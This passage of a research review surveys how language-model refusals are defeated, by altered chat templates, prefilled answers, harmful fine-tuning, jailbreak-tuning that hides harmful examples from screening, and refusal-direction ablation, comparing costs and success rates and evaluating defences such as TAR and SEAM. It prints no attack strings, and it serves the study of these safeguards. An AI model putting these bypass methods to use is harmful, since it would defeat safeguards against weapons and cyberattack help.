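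The true rates may be somewhat lower. Shen and colleagues measured success on the same 520 requests they used to search for templates, so the templates may fit those requests unusually well. Their automatic judge matched human labels 88% of the time and counted about 8% of failed attempts as successes.

Customers of hosted services usually can't change the template, so Shen and colleagues tried imitating their altered templates inside ordinary prompts, using 100 of the requests on five commercial models. The best five imitations for each model succeeded on between 80% and 100% of requests, and the best single one on between 40% and 100%. A person can therefore do the demanding search on an open-weight model and use the result against related hosted models, at least until the provider notices and blocks that text.

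Some weaknesses that appear in template tests come from distillation, which means training a model to imitate a larger one. Developers often make small models this way. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), distilled models gave in to harmful requests more often than the models they started from. The researchers found this in all three model families they tested, with and without the chat template. A distilled model may therefore refuse harmful requests less often even before anyone changes its configuration.

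### Prefilled answers

A prefill requires no search and leaves the template intact. Struppek and colleagues ran the largest test of prefills so far, on 50 open-weight models from six providers. Their main set of 179 requests focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They devised 23 prefill strategies and wrote five variants of each, which gave 115 prefilled attempts per request.

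Struppek and colleagues also sent each request 115 times with no prefill, which helps separate the effect of the prefill from that of repeated attempts. Without a prefill, DeepSeek-R1 still gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests.

Two language models judged the answers. One scored from 0 to 5 how much an answer would help somebody do harm, and the other labelled it harmful or not. An attempt counted as a success only if the first judge scored the answer at least 4 and the second labelled it harmful. Neither judge saw the prefill, so they couldn't score the attacker's words as the model's.

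Struppek and colleagues report two success rates. Let $S(r,a)$ be 1 if any of the five variants of strategy $a$ works on request $r$, and 0 otherwise. With $R$ as the set of requests,

$$\text{best strategy} = \max_a \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} S(r,a), \qquad \text{any strategy} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \max_a S(r,a).$$

The first case is a person who tries one effective jailbreak prompt five times on each request, and the second is someone who tries every prompt in the collection.

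With the best single strategy, the success rate was 74% on GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and over 90% on DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking, the larger gpt-oss model and the version of Qwen3-Next that answers without a separate reasoning stage. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, which reasons before answering, the best general-purpose strategy worked on only 32% of requests. With all 23 strategies available, the success rate was close to 100% on nearly every model and 75% on Qwen3-Next Thinking.

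The results for the older Qwen3 reasoning models show how prefills compare with an equal number of plain requests.

| Qwen3 model, by parameters | Five plain requests | Best strategy, five prefills | 115 plain requests | Any strategy, 115 prefills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 55.3% | 81.6% | 74.9% | 91.6% |
| 4 billion | 14.0% | 74.3% | 31.8% | 92.2% |
| 8 billion | 17.9% | 68.7% | 41.9% | 95.0% |
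| 14 billion | 16.2% | 55.3% | 40.2% | 96.1% |
| 30 billion | 11.2% | 53.1% | 23.5% | 89.9% |
| 32 billion | 27.9% | 81.6% | 65.9% | 97.8% |

The column for five plain requests makes repeated asking look slightly more effective than it is, because Struppek and colleagues split the 115 answers into groups of five and reported the best group. Even so, five prefills worked far better than 115 plain requests on the 8-billion-parameter model.

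Larger models were not reliably harder to attack. The smallest Qwen3 model complied with plain requests more often than any of the larger ones, but every model complied with about 90% or more of requests when an attacker could try every prefill. Other model families showed much the same pattern, though in one of them, a later series of Qwen3 reasoning models, the larger versions were easier to attack.

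The wording of the prefill mattered much more. Generic prefills, which only express agreement, succeeded on 19.6% of requests on average across six large models. Prefills tailored to the request succeeded on 47.1%, and the three most effective strategies on 67% to 74%. Somebody who tries the first prefill that comes to mind will probably fail on most requests, even with five attempts at each, but would usually succeed with a good strategy from someone else.

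Tailoring prefills to a particular model can make them much more effective. The gpt-oss models reason in a separate stage before writing a final answer. Prefills placed in that stage mostly failed, and all 115 together succeeded on only 25% of requests to the larger model. Prefills that made the models skip their reasoning succeeded on at least 99% of requests for both sizes.

But skipping the reasoning made gpt-oss less capable. The larger model normally solves 96.2% of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics test, and almost every strategy cut this by 10 to 54 percentage points. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell by 14.8 points on average.

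Struppek and colleagues then studied how gpt-oss responds to borderline requests and wrote a prefill to suit it. The prefill left the reasoning stage in place, succeeded on 92.2% of the harmful requests and lowered scores by only 4.8 points in mathematics and 4.1 in science. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, a tailored prefill raised success from 32% to 55%, and a refined version raised it to 84%. They say this took no extensive work, but they are specialists, and a beginner might not know what to look for.

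How much the lost ability matters depends on the task. Struppek and colleagues point out that many harmful requests call for facts more than for reasoning, and that the Qwen3-Next models lost little or nothing under most prefills anyway. They tested mostly general questions and expect prefills to work on specialised technical problems too, though perhaps less well. (They also compared prefills with modified copies of three models, which had success rates similar to those of the whole collection of prefills.)

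### From a success rate to a person at a keyboard

The 74% rate on GLM-4.7 counts a request as a success if any of five variants worked. A single attempt would succeed 74% of the time if all five variants worked on the same requests, but only about 15% of the time if each worked on different ones. The actual single-attempt rate is somewhere between the two, and the possible range is much wider for the rates based on 115 attempts.

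This matters less for a model run at home than for a hosted service, where repeated attempts at the same forbidden question may get an account banned. An impulsive user may also give up after two or three refusals, and neither rate describes such a user.

With most of the reasoning models, the harmful material appeared almost entirely in the reasoning, and the final answer was often a refusal. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successes because the reasoning typically contained organised instructions or working code. That is fair when someone runs the model at home and can read all of its output. Some apps hide the reasoning or show only a summary, and their users would see a refusal.

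Neither judge checked whether the instructions were correct. When Struppek and colleagues read some of the answers themselves, they found only a few wrong verdicts, but they didn't check the facts either, because that would have required weapons specialists. They argue that most of the harmful answers are probably right because the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions. This argument is reasonable for general information but less convincing for a long technical procedure, where one mistake can ruin the result.

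Cruder methods of judging answers can mislead much more. When Jiang and colleagues removed Vicuna's template, 90.6% of its answers contained no stock refusal phrase, but a second model judged only 40.4% harmful. Many of the remaining answers neither refused the request nor helped with it.

None of these experiments tested novices, so none measured how much skill a prefill takes. The researchers already understood chat templates and knew where a prefill goes. They also had a modified copy write most of their prefills, and anyone able to run that copy already has a model that doesn't refuse, though it is weaker than the largest models tested. A novice would more likely write a generic prefill by hand or copy a better one from someone else. We don't know how many novices would manage either, or how long it would take them.

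### Training models to resist prefills

A little algebra shows why prefills work so well on models whose refusal training is shallow. Write a harmful answer as $h$, its first token as $h_1$ and the rest as $h_{>1}$. The probability that the model produces the whole answer to a request $x$ is

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\; P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Refusal training can bring this close to zero by reducing only the first factor. A prefill supplies $h_1$, so only the second factor remains, and the training may hardly have changed it.

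Qi and colleagues tested prefilled answers on a small Llama 2 chat model. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and with 40 tokens it did so in 57.0%. They then trained the model on 256 examples of answers that begin with up to 100 harmful tokens and then turn to refusal. This directly reduces the chance that the model will continue a harmful answer, at many different starting points. After the training, the same prefills succeeded in 2.8% and 4.5% of cases.

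The training also helped against other attacks. The success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% for an attack that uses automated search to find text to add to the prompt, and from 54.9% to 11.3% for one that changes how the software picks tokens. The retrained model was slightly less useful, winning 49.5% of the time in a standard comparison with an older model's answers, down from 51.8% for the original. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the refusals, though in several tests it succeeded less often than before.

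Jiang and colleagues also found that training on attacks worked against changed templates and prefills, but it made their model significantly worse at ordinary tasks. Qi and colleagues had mixed in harmless requests, with the model's original answers to them, to prevent such a loss. This may explain part of the difference.

Later work has tried to make refusal deeper by other means. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training three models in stages. This method suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as a standard method over the first 128 tokens. The effect persisted well into the answer, with a 2.7-fold increase between the 20th and the 100th token. The models also resisted prefills better.

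*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a defense designed for prompt attacks and also tests it against prefills of 5 to 25 tokens. The prefills' average success rate across five models fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. It stayed at or below 5.5% for three of the models, so it must still have averaged at least 46% for the other two. The researchers conclude that some models may need training aimed specifically at prefills.

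A model that has learned to resist one list of openings may only have memorised the list. To guard against this, *INSEP* (2026), a defence meant mainly for refusal-direction ablation, was trained on 86 agreeable openings and tested on a separate set. A stricter test would let the attacker study the finished model first, as Struppek and colleagues did with gpt-oss. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) partly meets this standard. Its model drafts an answer and checks it before replying, and the test used a prefill made to fit that format. Adding the prefill to plain requests and to three kinds of reworded requests lowered the model's safety score by only 3.68% on average.

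Researchers also have to decide what to measure. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), which takes its prefills from the strategies of Struppek and colleagues, the measure is the compliance that a prefill adds:

$$P(\text{comply} \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k}) - P(\text{comply} \mid x).$$

This isolates the effect of the prefill, but a model that complies with every plain request would score zero, as would one that never complies. A low score is reassuring only if the model also has a low rate of compliance with plain requests, and the terrorism pilot suggests that many models' rates are not low.

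Some defences do not change a model's weights. *J-Anchor* (2026) describes software that measures the model's internal signs of harm and refusal before the model reads the prefill, then uses them to steer it back towards refusing as it writes. A hosted service could add this software without retraining the model, but someone running a downloaded model can leave it out, just as they can leave out a filter.

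## Tests of removing refusal from the weights

Since 2023, researchers have also measured how much work it takes to remove refusal from a model's weights, mostly on models with fewer than 100 billion parameters. They report costs of twenty cents to a few hundred dollars.

### A handful of examples

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) took two models that refused nearly everything harmful and trained each on ten harmful requests with compliant answers. They then gave the models 330 other harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5 (most harmful). After the training, the share of answers scored 5 rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50% for a small Llama 2 chat model. With 50 training examples, the Llama model's share reached about 80%.

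OpenAI ran the GPT-3.5 training on its own machines and charged less than $0.20 for it. The developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to train the refusals in.

Qi and colleagues also tried training examples with nothing harmful in them. Ten conversations that only taught obedience raised the rate of harmful answers to 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and to as much as 72.1% for Llama 2, and no moderation tool they tried flagged any of the ten. Ordinary data for teaching a model to follow instructions better had a smaller effect, in one test raising the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. A company that customises an open-weight model for its website may therefore weaken the model's refusals without noticing, and its customers could then get harmful answers without having to trick the model.

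A provider that controls the fine-tuning can mix refusals into the customer's examples. Adding 100 refusals to 100 harmful examples cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 91.8% to 23%, which is still far above its rate before fine-tuning.

### From hours to minutes

Llama 2's smallest chat model was easy to train on modest equipment, but removing refusal from larger models might have been expensive. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used one processor and a budget below $200 to undo the safety training of three sizes of Llama 2, up to 70 billion parameters, and of another open-weight model, Mixtral. The largest Llama then refused about 1% of harmful requests on two tests and kept its scores on two tests of general ability.

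Nine months later, the price had dropped again. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) of Palisade Research reported that a standard method removed refusals from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in five minutes for under $0.50, and from the 70-billion-parameter version in 45 minutes for under $2.50. Both runs used a single rented processor. Newer methods cut the times to one minute and 30 minutes respectively. On a free cloud service, the smaller model took half an hour.

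Removing refusal became this cheap because fine-tuning in general did. Retraining every weight of a 65-billion-parameter model takes more than 780 gigabytes of memory. The cheaper methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra numbers that adjust their effect. There are thousands of times fewer of these numbers than there are weights in the model, and they fit in a file of less than 100 megabytes, which anyone can attach to their own copy of the model. The methods can also store the original weights less precisely, which saves more memory. Businesses use the same methods to customise models for harmless purposes, so the methods are unlikely to disappear.

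Volkov sums up the trend as hundreds of processor-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The direction is clear, but the first figure is an estimate. He started from a project that had fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model in 24 hours, and scaled it up to 65 billion:

$$\frac{65}{7} \times 24 \approx 223 \text{ hours}.$$

Volkov compared this larger model with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 because the two score about the same on a test of general knowledge. Part of the fall in cost, roughly a factor of eight, therefore comes from developers fitting the same ability into a smaller model. At a fixed size of 70 billion parameters, the reported cost drops 80-fold, from $200 in Lermen and colleagues' work to $2.50 in Volkov's. However, both figures are upper limits, and the $200 appears to have covered several models.

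Refusal-direction ablation needs no training, so it should cost even less. Volkov tested versions of both Llama 3 models that Arditi and colleagues had ablated on HarmBench, a common set of harmful requests. For requests about chemical and biological weapons or drugs, the attack success rate rose from 3.6% to 98.2% on the smaller model and from 7.1% to 100% on the larger one. Standard fine-tuning raised it to 96.4% on both.

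According to Volkov, it took 20 days for somebody to publish a good modified copy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. If removing refusal takes less than an hour of computing, computing time can't explain a wait that long. In the earlier example, prompt resistance stopped the most people during this interval, when they had no modified copy to switch to.

### Fine-tuning a model that its owner never released

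Some companies let customers fine-tune models whose weights stay on the company's servers. Most now screen the training examples, so the twenty-cent attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo might fail today. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this screening works. The researchers hid harmful examples among many harmless ones and added a jailbreak, a wording meant to get past refusals, to each harmful example. They used the same wording when they questioned the fine-tuned model, which had learned to comply with harmful requests that included it.

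An automatic judge scored the answers to 60 harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model refused and how specific and convincing the answer was. GPT-4o scored about 0.35 after training on plain harmful examples. Adding just an innocent request about writing style to the examples doubled the score, and adding the most effective jailbreaks brought models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic close to the maximum. Without fine-tuning, several strong prompt attacks scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models.

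Each training job on a closed model took between an hour and a half and four hours and cost $50 on average, 250 times what Qi and colleagues paid in 2023. The models and prices differ, but the cost must also be higher partly because an attacker who hides harmful examples among harmless ones has to pay for training on both. Screening can evidently make an attack more expensive, but not enough to deter a serious attacker.

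Murphy and colleagues conclude that releasing any model people can fine-tune also amounts to releasing its "evil twin". The phrase fits open-weight models better than hosted ones, because the hosting company can still delete the altered version.

In Murphy and colleagues' tests, the jailbreaks that worked best as ordinary prompts also tended to work best in fine-tuning. This is consistent with both kinds of attack exploiting a common weakness, in which case hardening a model against one may help against the other. They caution that they had few data points, and especially few prompts that worked well without fine-tuning. The connection could also help attackers, who can search for a good prompt with little effort and then use it in fine-tuning. But attackers don't need a jailbreak for most open-weight models, because ablation or fine-tuning on plain harmful examples can already remove refusal.

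### How much removal releases, by size of model

A model that complies with everything but knows very little is not much of a danger. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), also at FAR.AI, tried to take account of this in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. Let $A$ be the share of multiple-choice questions on a dangerous subject that a model answers correctly, and $C$ the share of harmful requests on that subject that it complies with. Their estimate of the model's usable dangerous ability is the product $AC$, and the safety gap is the amount by which removal increases it:

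$$G = A_{\text{after}}\,C_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}\,C_{\text{before}}.$$

The multiple-choice questions are harmless in themselves, so models seldom refuse them. The harmful requests, more than a thousand in all, concern biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models before and after fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples, and before and after ablation. Multiplying their published rates for biology gives these values of $AC$ for Llama 3:

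| Parameters | As released | After harmful fine-tuning | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 3 billion | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| 8 billion | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 405 billion | 0.03 | 0.68 | no usable version |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models grow. The gap is wider for the largest model than for the smallest, but it doesn't widen with every increase in size. With fine-tuning, it is 0.53 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.49 for the 70-billion-parameter one, which already complied with 18% of the requests before it was altered. The altered models' scores, unlike the gap, rise with every increase in size.

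In the Qwen family, the gap grows with model size for another reason. The two smallest models complied with about three-quarters of the requests about biological weapons before anyone altered them, so there was little refusal to remove. Ablation produced a gap of only 0.10 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.65 for the 72-billion-parameter model, which complied with 21% of the requests as released. A small safety gap can therefore mean that a model had few safeguards to begin with.

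The multiplication also makes small models look better relative to large ones. Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of 0.25. If $A$ is rescaled so that guessing scores zero, the fine-tuned 405-billion-parameter model scores about 2.6 times as high as the fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model, instead of about twice as high.

These results support Wallace and colleagues' complaint about testing only the released version of an open-weight model. The released 405-billion-parameter Llama looks about as safe as the released 3-billion-parameter one. The results also suggest that the dispute over prompt resistance matters more for large models, which can help more once they comply.

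Harmless fine-tuning also made the models much more likely to comply with dangerous requests. After training on 50 safe examples, many of them explicit refusals, the 8-billion-parameter Llama complied with 74% of the requests about biological weapons, up from none. The 405-billion-parameter model went from 3% to 60%.

### Whether "minutes" holds for a trillion parameters

Large models don't seem to need more harmful examples than small ones. The same 51 examples raised the 405-billion-parameter Llama's compliance with requests about biological weapons from 3% to 80%. Larger models do need more memory, and therefore more engineering.

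Dombrowski and colleagues' software could alter models of up to about 300 billion parameters on their machine, which had eight top-end processors. They had to build a separate system that stored the weights less precisely to fine-tune the 405-billion-parameter Llama, and they never produced a good ablated version of it. Ablation also failed at the small end of the range, on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, because they couldn't find a signal that controlled refusal without disturbing harmless answers.

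Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, one of several recent open-weight models that are larger still, has about a trillion parameters. *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026) puts the computing cost of removing its refusals at under $500 and the time at about ten hours. If cost grew in proportion to size, Volkov's figure for 70 billion parameters would become about $36 for a trillion, one-fourteenth of the $500 limit. Cost may grow faster than size because work on a model this large needs several processors at once and any failed attempts are more expensive.

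Models like K2.5 are also built differently from the Llama models in the older tests. Much of the network is divided into components called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. Refusal appears to be spread widely through such networks, which makes it harder to suppress by erasing a single signal. A relative newcomer to AI safety, who spent about $650 on rented processors, tested simple steering on K2.5, which shifts the model's internal activity while it runs. They reported that it removed most of the model's political bias but worked much less well on its refusals.

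| Year | Model altered | Computing bill | Time reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's service | under $0.20 | not reported |
| 2023 | Llama 2 chat models, up to 70 billion parameters | under $200 | not reported |
| 2024 | Llama 3, 8 billion | under $0.50 | 5 minutes |
| 2024 | Llama 3, 70 billion | under $2.50 | 45 minutes |
| 2025 | Closed models, through their owners' services | about $50 | 1.5 to 4 hours |
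| 2025 | Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, 8 billion | not reported | about 15 minutes |
| 2026 | Kimi K2.5, about 1 trillion | under $500 | about 10 hours |

So "minutes" is accurate for models that fit on one processor but misleading for the largest ones. The difference between $2.50 and $500 may not matter much to the argument over prompt resistance, though, because only the person who makes the modified copy pays. Spread over a thousand downloads, $500 is fifty cents each, although the higher cost may still delay the first copy.

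### Data, labour and the machine to run it on

Computing is the easiest cost to measure and, for small models, probably the least important. Data costs almost nothing. Ablation needs no fine-tuning examples. Volkov fine-tuned on thousands, but Murphy and colleagues found that ten harmful examples, few enough to write by hand, could remove nearly all refusals.

Labour is harder to judge because the published times mostly cover the successful run. They leave out the hours spent learning the method, fixing errors and discarding versions that still refused or produced nonsense. Murphy and colleagues say that removing GPT-4.1's safeguards took ten minutes of engineering and less than an hour in total, but they had already worked out the attack on several other models. Dombrowski and colleagues built an automatic search into their software because small differences in the settings can decide whether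 removal succeeds. Automated removal tools can spare less experienced people some of this work if they support the model.

None of these studies timed beginners at the task. Specialists can remove refusals from a small model in minutes, but we can only guess how long it would take someone who has never trained a model. Much of the disagreement over whether removal is "easy" stems from this uncertainty.

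The last cost is the hardware to run the altered model. Everyone who runs the model independently has to pay this in full, even if someone else removed the refusals. At four bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about 500 gigabytes, so it needs at least seven processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Volkov's figures imply that renting one processor cost no more than about $3.30 an hour in 2024. At that price, seven would cost about $23 an hour, and an evening's use would cost more than removing the refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model. Downloading 500 gigabytes over a 100-megabit home connection takes about 11 hours.

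But the original model needs the same machine and the same download, so the hardware costs the same whether someone uses a prefill or a modified copy. That cost matters only to people who can't afford the machine and have to use a hosted service, which may offer prefill but no modified copy. Prompt resistance may therefore protect against a larger share of potential misusers for the largest models than for a model that fits on a laptop, even though removing refusal costs only a few hundred dollars.

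### What removal does to the model's abilities

On most tests, removing refusal damages a model's abilities only slightly. Volkov ran six short tests of general ability on the two Llama 3 models, and most scores rose or fell by no more than two or three percentage points. The tests are approximate, so differences of that size may be noise. The smaller model's score on one common-sense reasoning test rose by more than four points after fine-tuning.

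Mathematics was the exception. Standard fine-tuning lowered the smaller model's score on school-level word problems from 76% to 67.6%, and the larger model's from 91.6% to 87%. A newer fine-tuning method lowered the larger model's score to 83.8%. After ablation, the smaller model scored 71.4% and the larger one 92.5%, slightly above its original score.

Dombrowski and colleagues found a similar difference between the methods when they asked for written answers to 100 trivia questions and had another model grade them:

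| Llama 3 model | As released | After harmful fine-tuning | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80% | 58% | 81% |
| 3 billion | 89% | 74% | 87% |
| 8 billion | 93% | 70% | 92% |
| 70 billion | 97% | 84% | 98% |
| 405 billion | 97% | 92% | no usable version |

Fine-tuning lowered the quality of every model, though the largest lost the least, while ablation barely changed quality. The multiple-choice scores had shown almost no loss from either method, probably because the tests require so little of the model. Dombrowski and colleagues checked which of the four letters the model gave the highest probability, so a model could score well and still write poor answers. Multiple-choice tests alone would therefore miss much of the harm that removing refusal does to a model.

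Fine-tuning doesn't always cause the loss either. Murphy and colleagues found that three of four OpenAI models kept about the same general-knowledge scores after jailbreak-tuning. The fourth, GPT-4.1 mini, scored worse after every kind of fine-tuning they tried. These scores also come from a multiple-choice test, so the same doubt applies to them.

For the cheapest-route argument, this means a modified copy of a mid-sized model is usually nearly a full substitute for the original. In the earlier example, one patient person in five got nothing useful from a copy. Ablated models with 8 to 70 billion parameters seem to do better than that, at least on harmless questions, but badly fine-tuned models may do worse.

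### Whether the answers would help anyone

A model that has stopped refusing may still give wrong answers. The attack success rates don't show this because, for most of HarmBench, an answer counts as harmful if the model makes a real attempt, even if it writes malicious code that doesn't run. Requests to reproduce copyrighted text are an exception, because the answer succeeds only if the text is right. In Volkov's results, removing refusal brought no clear gain on those requests. The smaller Llama 3 succeeded on 27% before removal, 17% after standard fine-tuning and 27% after ablation. The larger one succeeded on 33% before removal, 32% after fine-tuning and 38% after ablation.

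Copyrighted text is an unusual case because a model has either memorized a passage or hasn't, but the result still shows how much a success rate can depend on whether anyone checks the answers.

Murphy and colleagues acknowledge the same problem. Their judge can assess whether an answer is direct, specific and convincing, but not whether it is correct or complete. Nearly every model they fine-tuned reached the top of the scale, so they regard the models' competence at harmful tasks as the key remaining question. That competence is hard to measure because a public test with expert answers on weapons could itself serve as a manual.

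Dombrowski and colleagues get around this difficulty by multiplying knowledge by compliance, but this assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on harmless questions about the same subject. They acknowledge that the product would be too high if models are less accurate on the dangerous ones. Picking the right option out of four is also much easier than writing a long procedure without mistakes. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete ten steps without an error about 60% of the time, and thirty steps about 21% of the time. An expert could spot the errors and ask again, but a novice, for whom easy access matters most, often couldn't.

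That weakness applies equally to prefilled answers and to answers from an altered model, so it doesn't favour either route. But it limits what anyone can infer from a compliance rate of 98% or 100%. Compliance may be nearly all a person needs for insults, fraud messages or crude malware. It is only a small part of making a weapon that takes months of laboratory work, and these experiments, mostly single questions and answers, don't measure the rest of that task.

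## Tests that try both routes on the same model

The success rates so far for prefills and for altered weights come mostly from different models, requests and judges, so we can't tell from them which route works better. In a few experiments, researchers tried both routes on the same model.

### Prefilled originals and ablated copies

Struppek and colleagues compared three models from their prefill tests with ablated copies. They sent each copy the same 179 requests, five times each, without a prefill.

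| Model | Original, best general strategy (5 prefills) | Original, all strategies (115 prefills) | Ablated copy (5 plain requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 32% | 75% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | over 90% | close to 100% | 91.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 92% | at least 99% | 98.3% |

The copies roughly match the originals when the attacker can try every prefill on the originals, but that gives the attacker 115 attempts, compared with five for someone using a copy. With five attempts each, the copy of Qwen3-Next Thinking did far better than the prefilled original, and the two routes were close for the other two models. The refined prefill written for Qwen3-Next Thinking reached 84%, which closed the gap, but someone had to study the model to write it.

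Struppek and colleagues also compared the quality of answers from the prefilled original models and the ablated copies. For each request, they picked the most helpful answer from each, favouring longer ones, and had GPT-5.2 compare the two for clarity, completeness and depth. For gpt-oss-120b, GPT-5.2 rated the prefilled answer better in 86.9% of cases. For the Qwen models, it rated the ablated copy's answer better in 85.8% of cases for Instruct and 92.2% for Thinking. Tailored prefills raised the share of comparisons won by the original Thinking model from about 8% to 28.5%.

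The best prefilled answer could be picked from 115, while the copies' best answer could be picked from only five. This advantage for prefilling makes the Qwen result more convincing and the gpt-oss result less so. Struppek and colleagues call the comparison preliminary, and GPT-5.2 wasn't instructed to check whether the answers were factually correct. Still, neither route gives better answers on every model, so a developer can't assume that people will stop using prefills once a copy is available.

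The two routes also aren't independent in this experiment, because a modified (ablated) copy of Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 wrote the prefills for 20 of the 23 strategies. Somebody who can run that copy may still want to use the prefills on DeepSeek-R1, because it is about 25 times larger. They could run the small copy at home and use its prefills on a large model through a hosted service. Making the large model resist prefills would affect them, but taking down modified copies of it wouldn't.

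### Models trained to resist fine-tuning

Kuo and colleagues tried both routes on models trained with TAR or SEAM, two defences against harmful fine-tuning that work in opposite ways.

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, tries to make refusals survive an attack. During training, the software repeatedly simulates harmful fine-tuning, measures how far the attacked model prefers harmful answers to refusals, and adjusts the original weights to reduce that preference. If $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack, training minimises

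$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TAR}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked model still prefers to refuse.

SEAM instead tries to make the attack ruin the model. Fine-tuning works by moving the weights, step by step, in the direction that most quickly reduces the model's error on the training examples. Call that direction $g_{\text{harm}}$ for harmful examples and $g_{\text{benign}}$ for harmless ones. SEAM trains the model to make

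$$\cos(g_{\text{harm}}, g_{\text{benign}})$$

as low as possible. At $-1$ the two directions are exactly opposite, so each step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at ordinary tasks.

Both defences assume that the attacker will fine-tune. Ablation and prefill involve no fine-tuning, so they never set off SEAM's self-destruction, and TAR's simulated attacks don't include them. Kuo and colleagues applied each defence to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and measured attack success rates on BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests:

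| Version of the model | No attack | Prefill | Ablation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| With SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| With TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |

SEAM made the model refuse more plain requests but did little to stop ablation. TAR was much better at stopping ablation, but it also made the model less capable. The model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 68% to 47.4% with TAR, compared with 63% with SEAM. Some of TAR's apparent safety may therefore come from poorer answers, which a judge is less likely to call harmful.

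*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reaches a similar conclusion with different models. It covers Qwen3.5-9B, a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard, and SafeLM, a small model whose developers built safety into its first stage of training. One attack combined a malicious system prompt with a prefill, and the other was refusal-direction ablation. The paper reports substantial increases in harmful answers and concludes that safeguards against harmful fine-tuning remain brittle under these attacks, which take fewer resources than fine-tuning. It recommends that developers test a model against changes to prompts, internal activity and weights before releasing it.

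### Why the two prefill results look so different

Kuo and colleagues' prefill attack succeeded on only 20% of BeaverTails requests against an ordinary model, while the best prefill strategy in Struppek and colleagues' collection succeeded at least 74% of the time against most of their large models. These results appear to conflict on how strong an attack prefill is.

Most of the difference probably comes from the prefills. Kuo and colleagues used one generic opening for every request and acknowledge that a more elaborate one might do better. Struppek and colleagues' generic prefills averaged only 19.6%, even with five variants, far below their best strategies. The near-identical figures are partly luck, because the models and requests differed, but both papers' results suggest that a generic prefill usually fails.

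The number of attempts also differed. Kuo and colleagues gave prefill one attempt per request but counted the best of up to 96 ablated versions. Struppek and colleagues compared 115 prefills with five runs of each copy. The headline comparison therefore favours ablation in the first paper and prefill in the second.

Results from 96 versions don't represent a modified copy well, because whoever publishes one normally has to choose a single edit. Kuo and colleagues also tested fewer versions. On BeaverTails, a single version picked at random succeeded on 4% of requests to the SEAM model and 5% to the TAR model, hardly better than no attack. But an attacker can first test the versions on practice requests and keep the best one.

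| Test and defence | One generic prefill | One random ablated version | One version chosen by testing | Best of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, SEAM | 6% | 4% | 58% | 73% |
| BeaverTails, TAR | 9% | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| AdvBench, SEAM | 7% | 4% | 84% | 96% |
| AdvBench, TAR | 13% | 13% | 30% | 68% |
| HarmBench, SEAM | 10% | 5% | 8% | 93% |
| HarmBench, TAR | 27% | 30% | 40% | 77% |

The column for one chosen version comes closest to what someone who downloads a copy would get. By that measure, ablation beats a weak prefill by a wide margin on two of the three tests of SEAM. On the third, and on BeaverTails for TAR, ablation does no better than the prefill. A patient attacker can do much more with a few extra versions, though, and using the best five raised success on HarmBench for SEAM from 8% to 90%.

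The TAR figures call for particular caution because Kuo and colleagues report the full search inconsistently, giving 68% on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench in one place, and 62% and 33% in another. TAR looks like a strong defence against ablation only if the lower HarmBench figure is correct.

Counting the best of many attempts can also magnify a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly labelled 1% of failed answers as harmful, and its mistakes were independent, then 96 useless attempts would still produce at least one false success for

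$$1 - 0.99^{96} \approx 62\%$$

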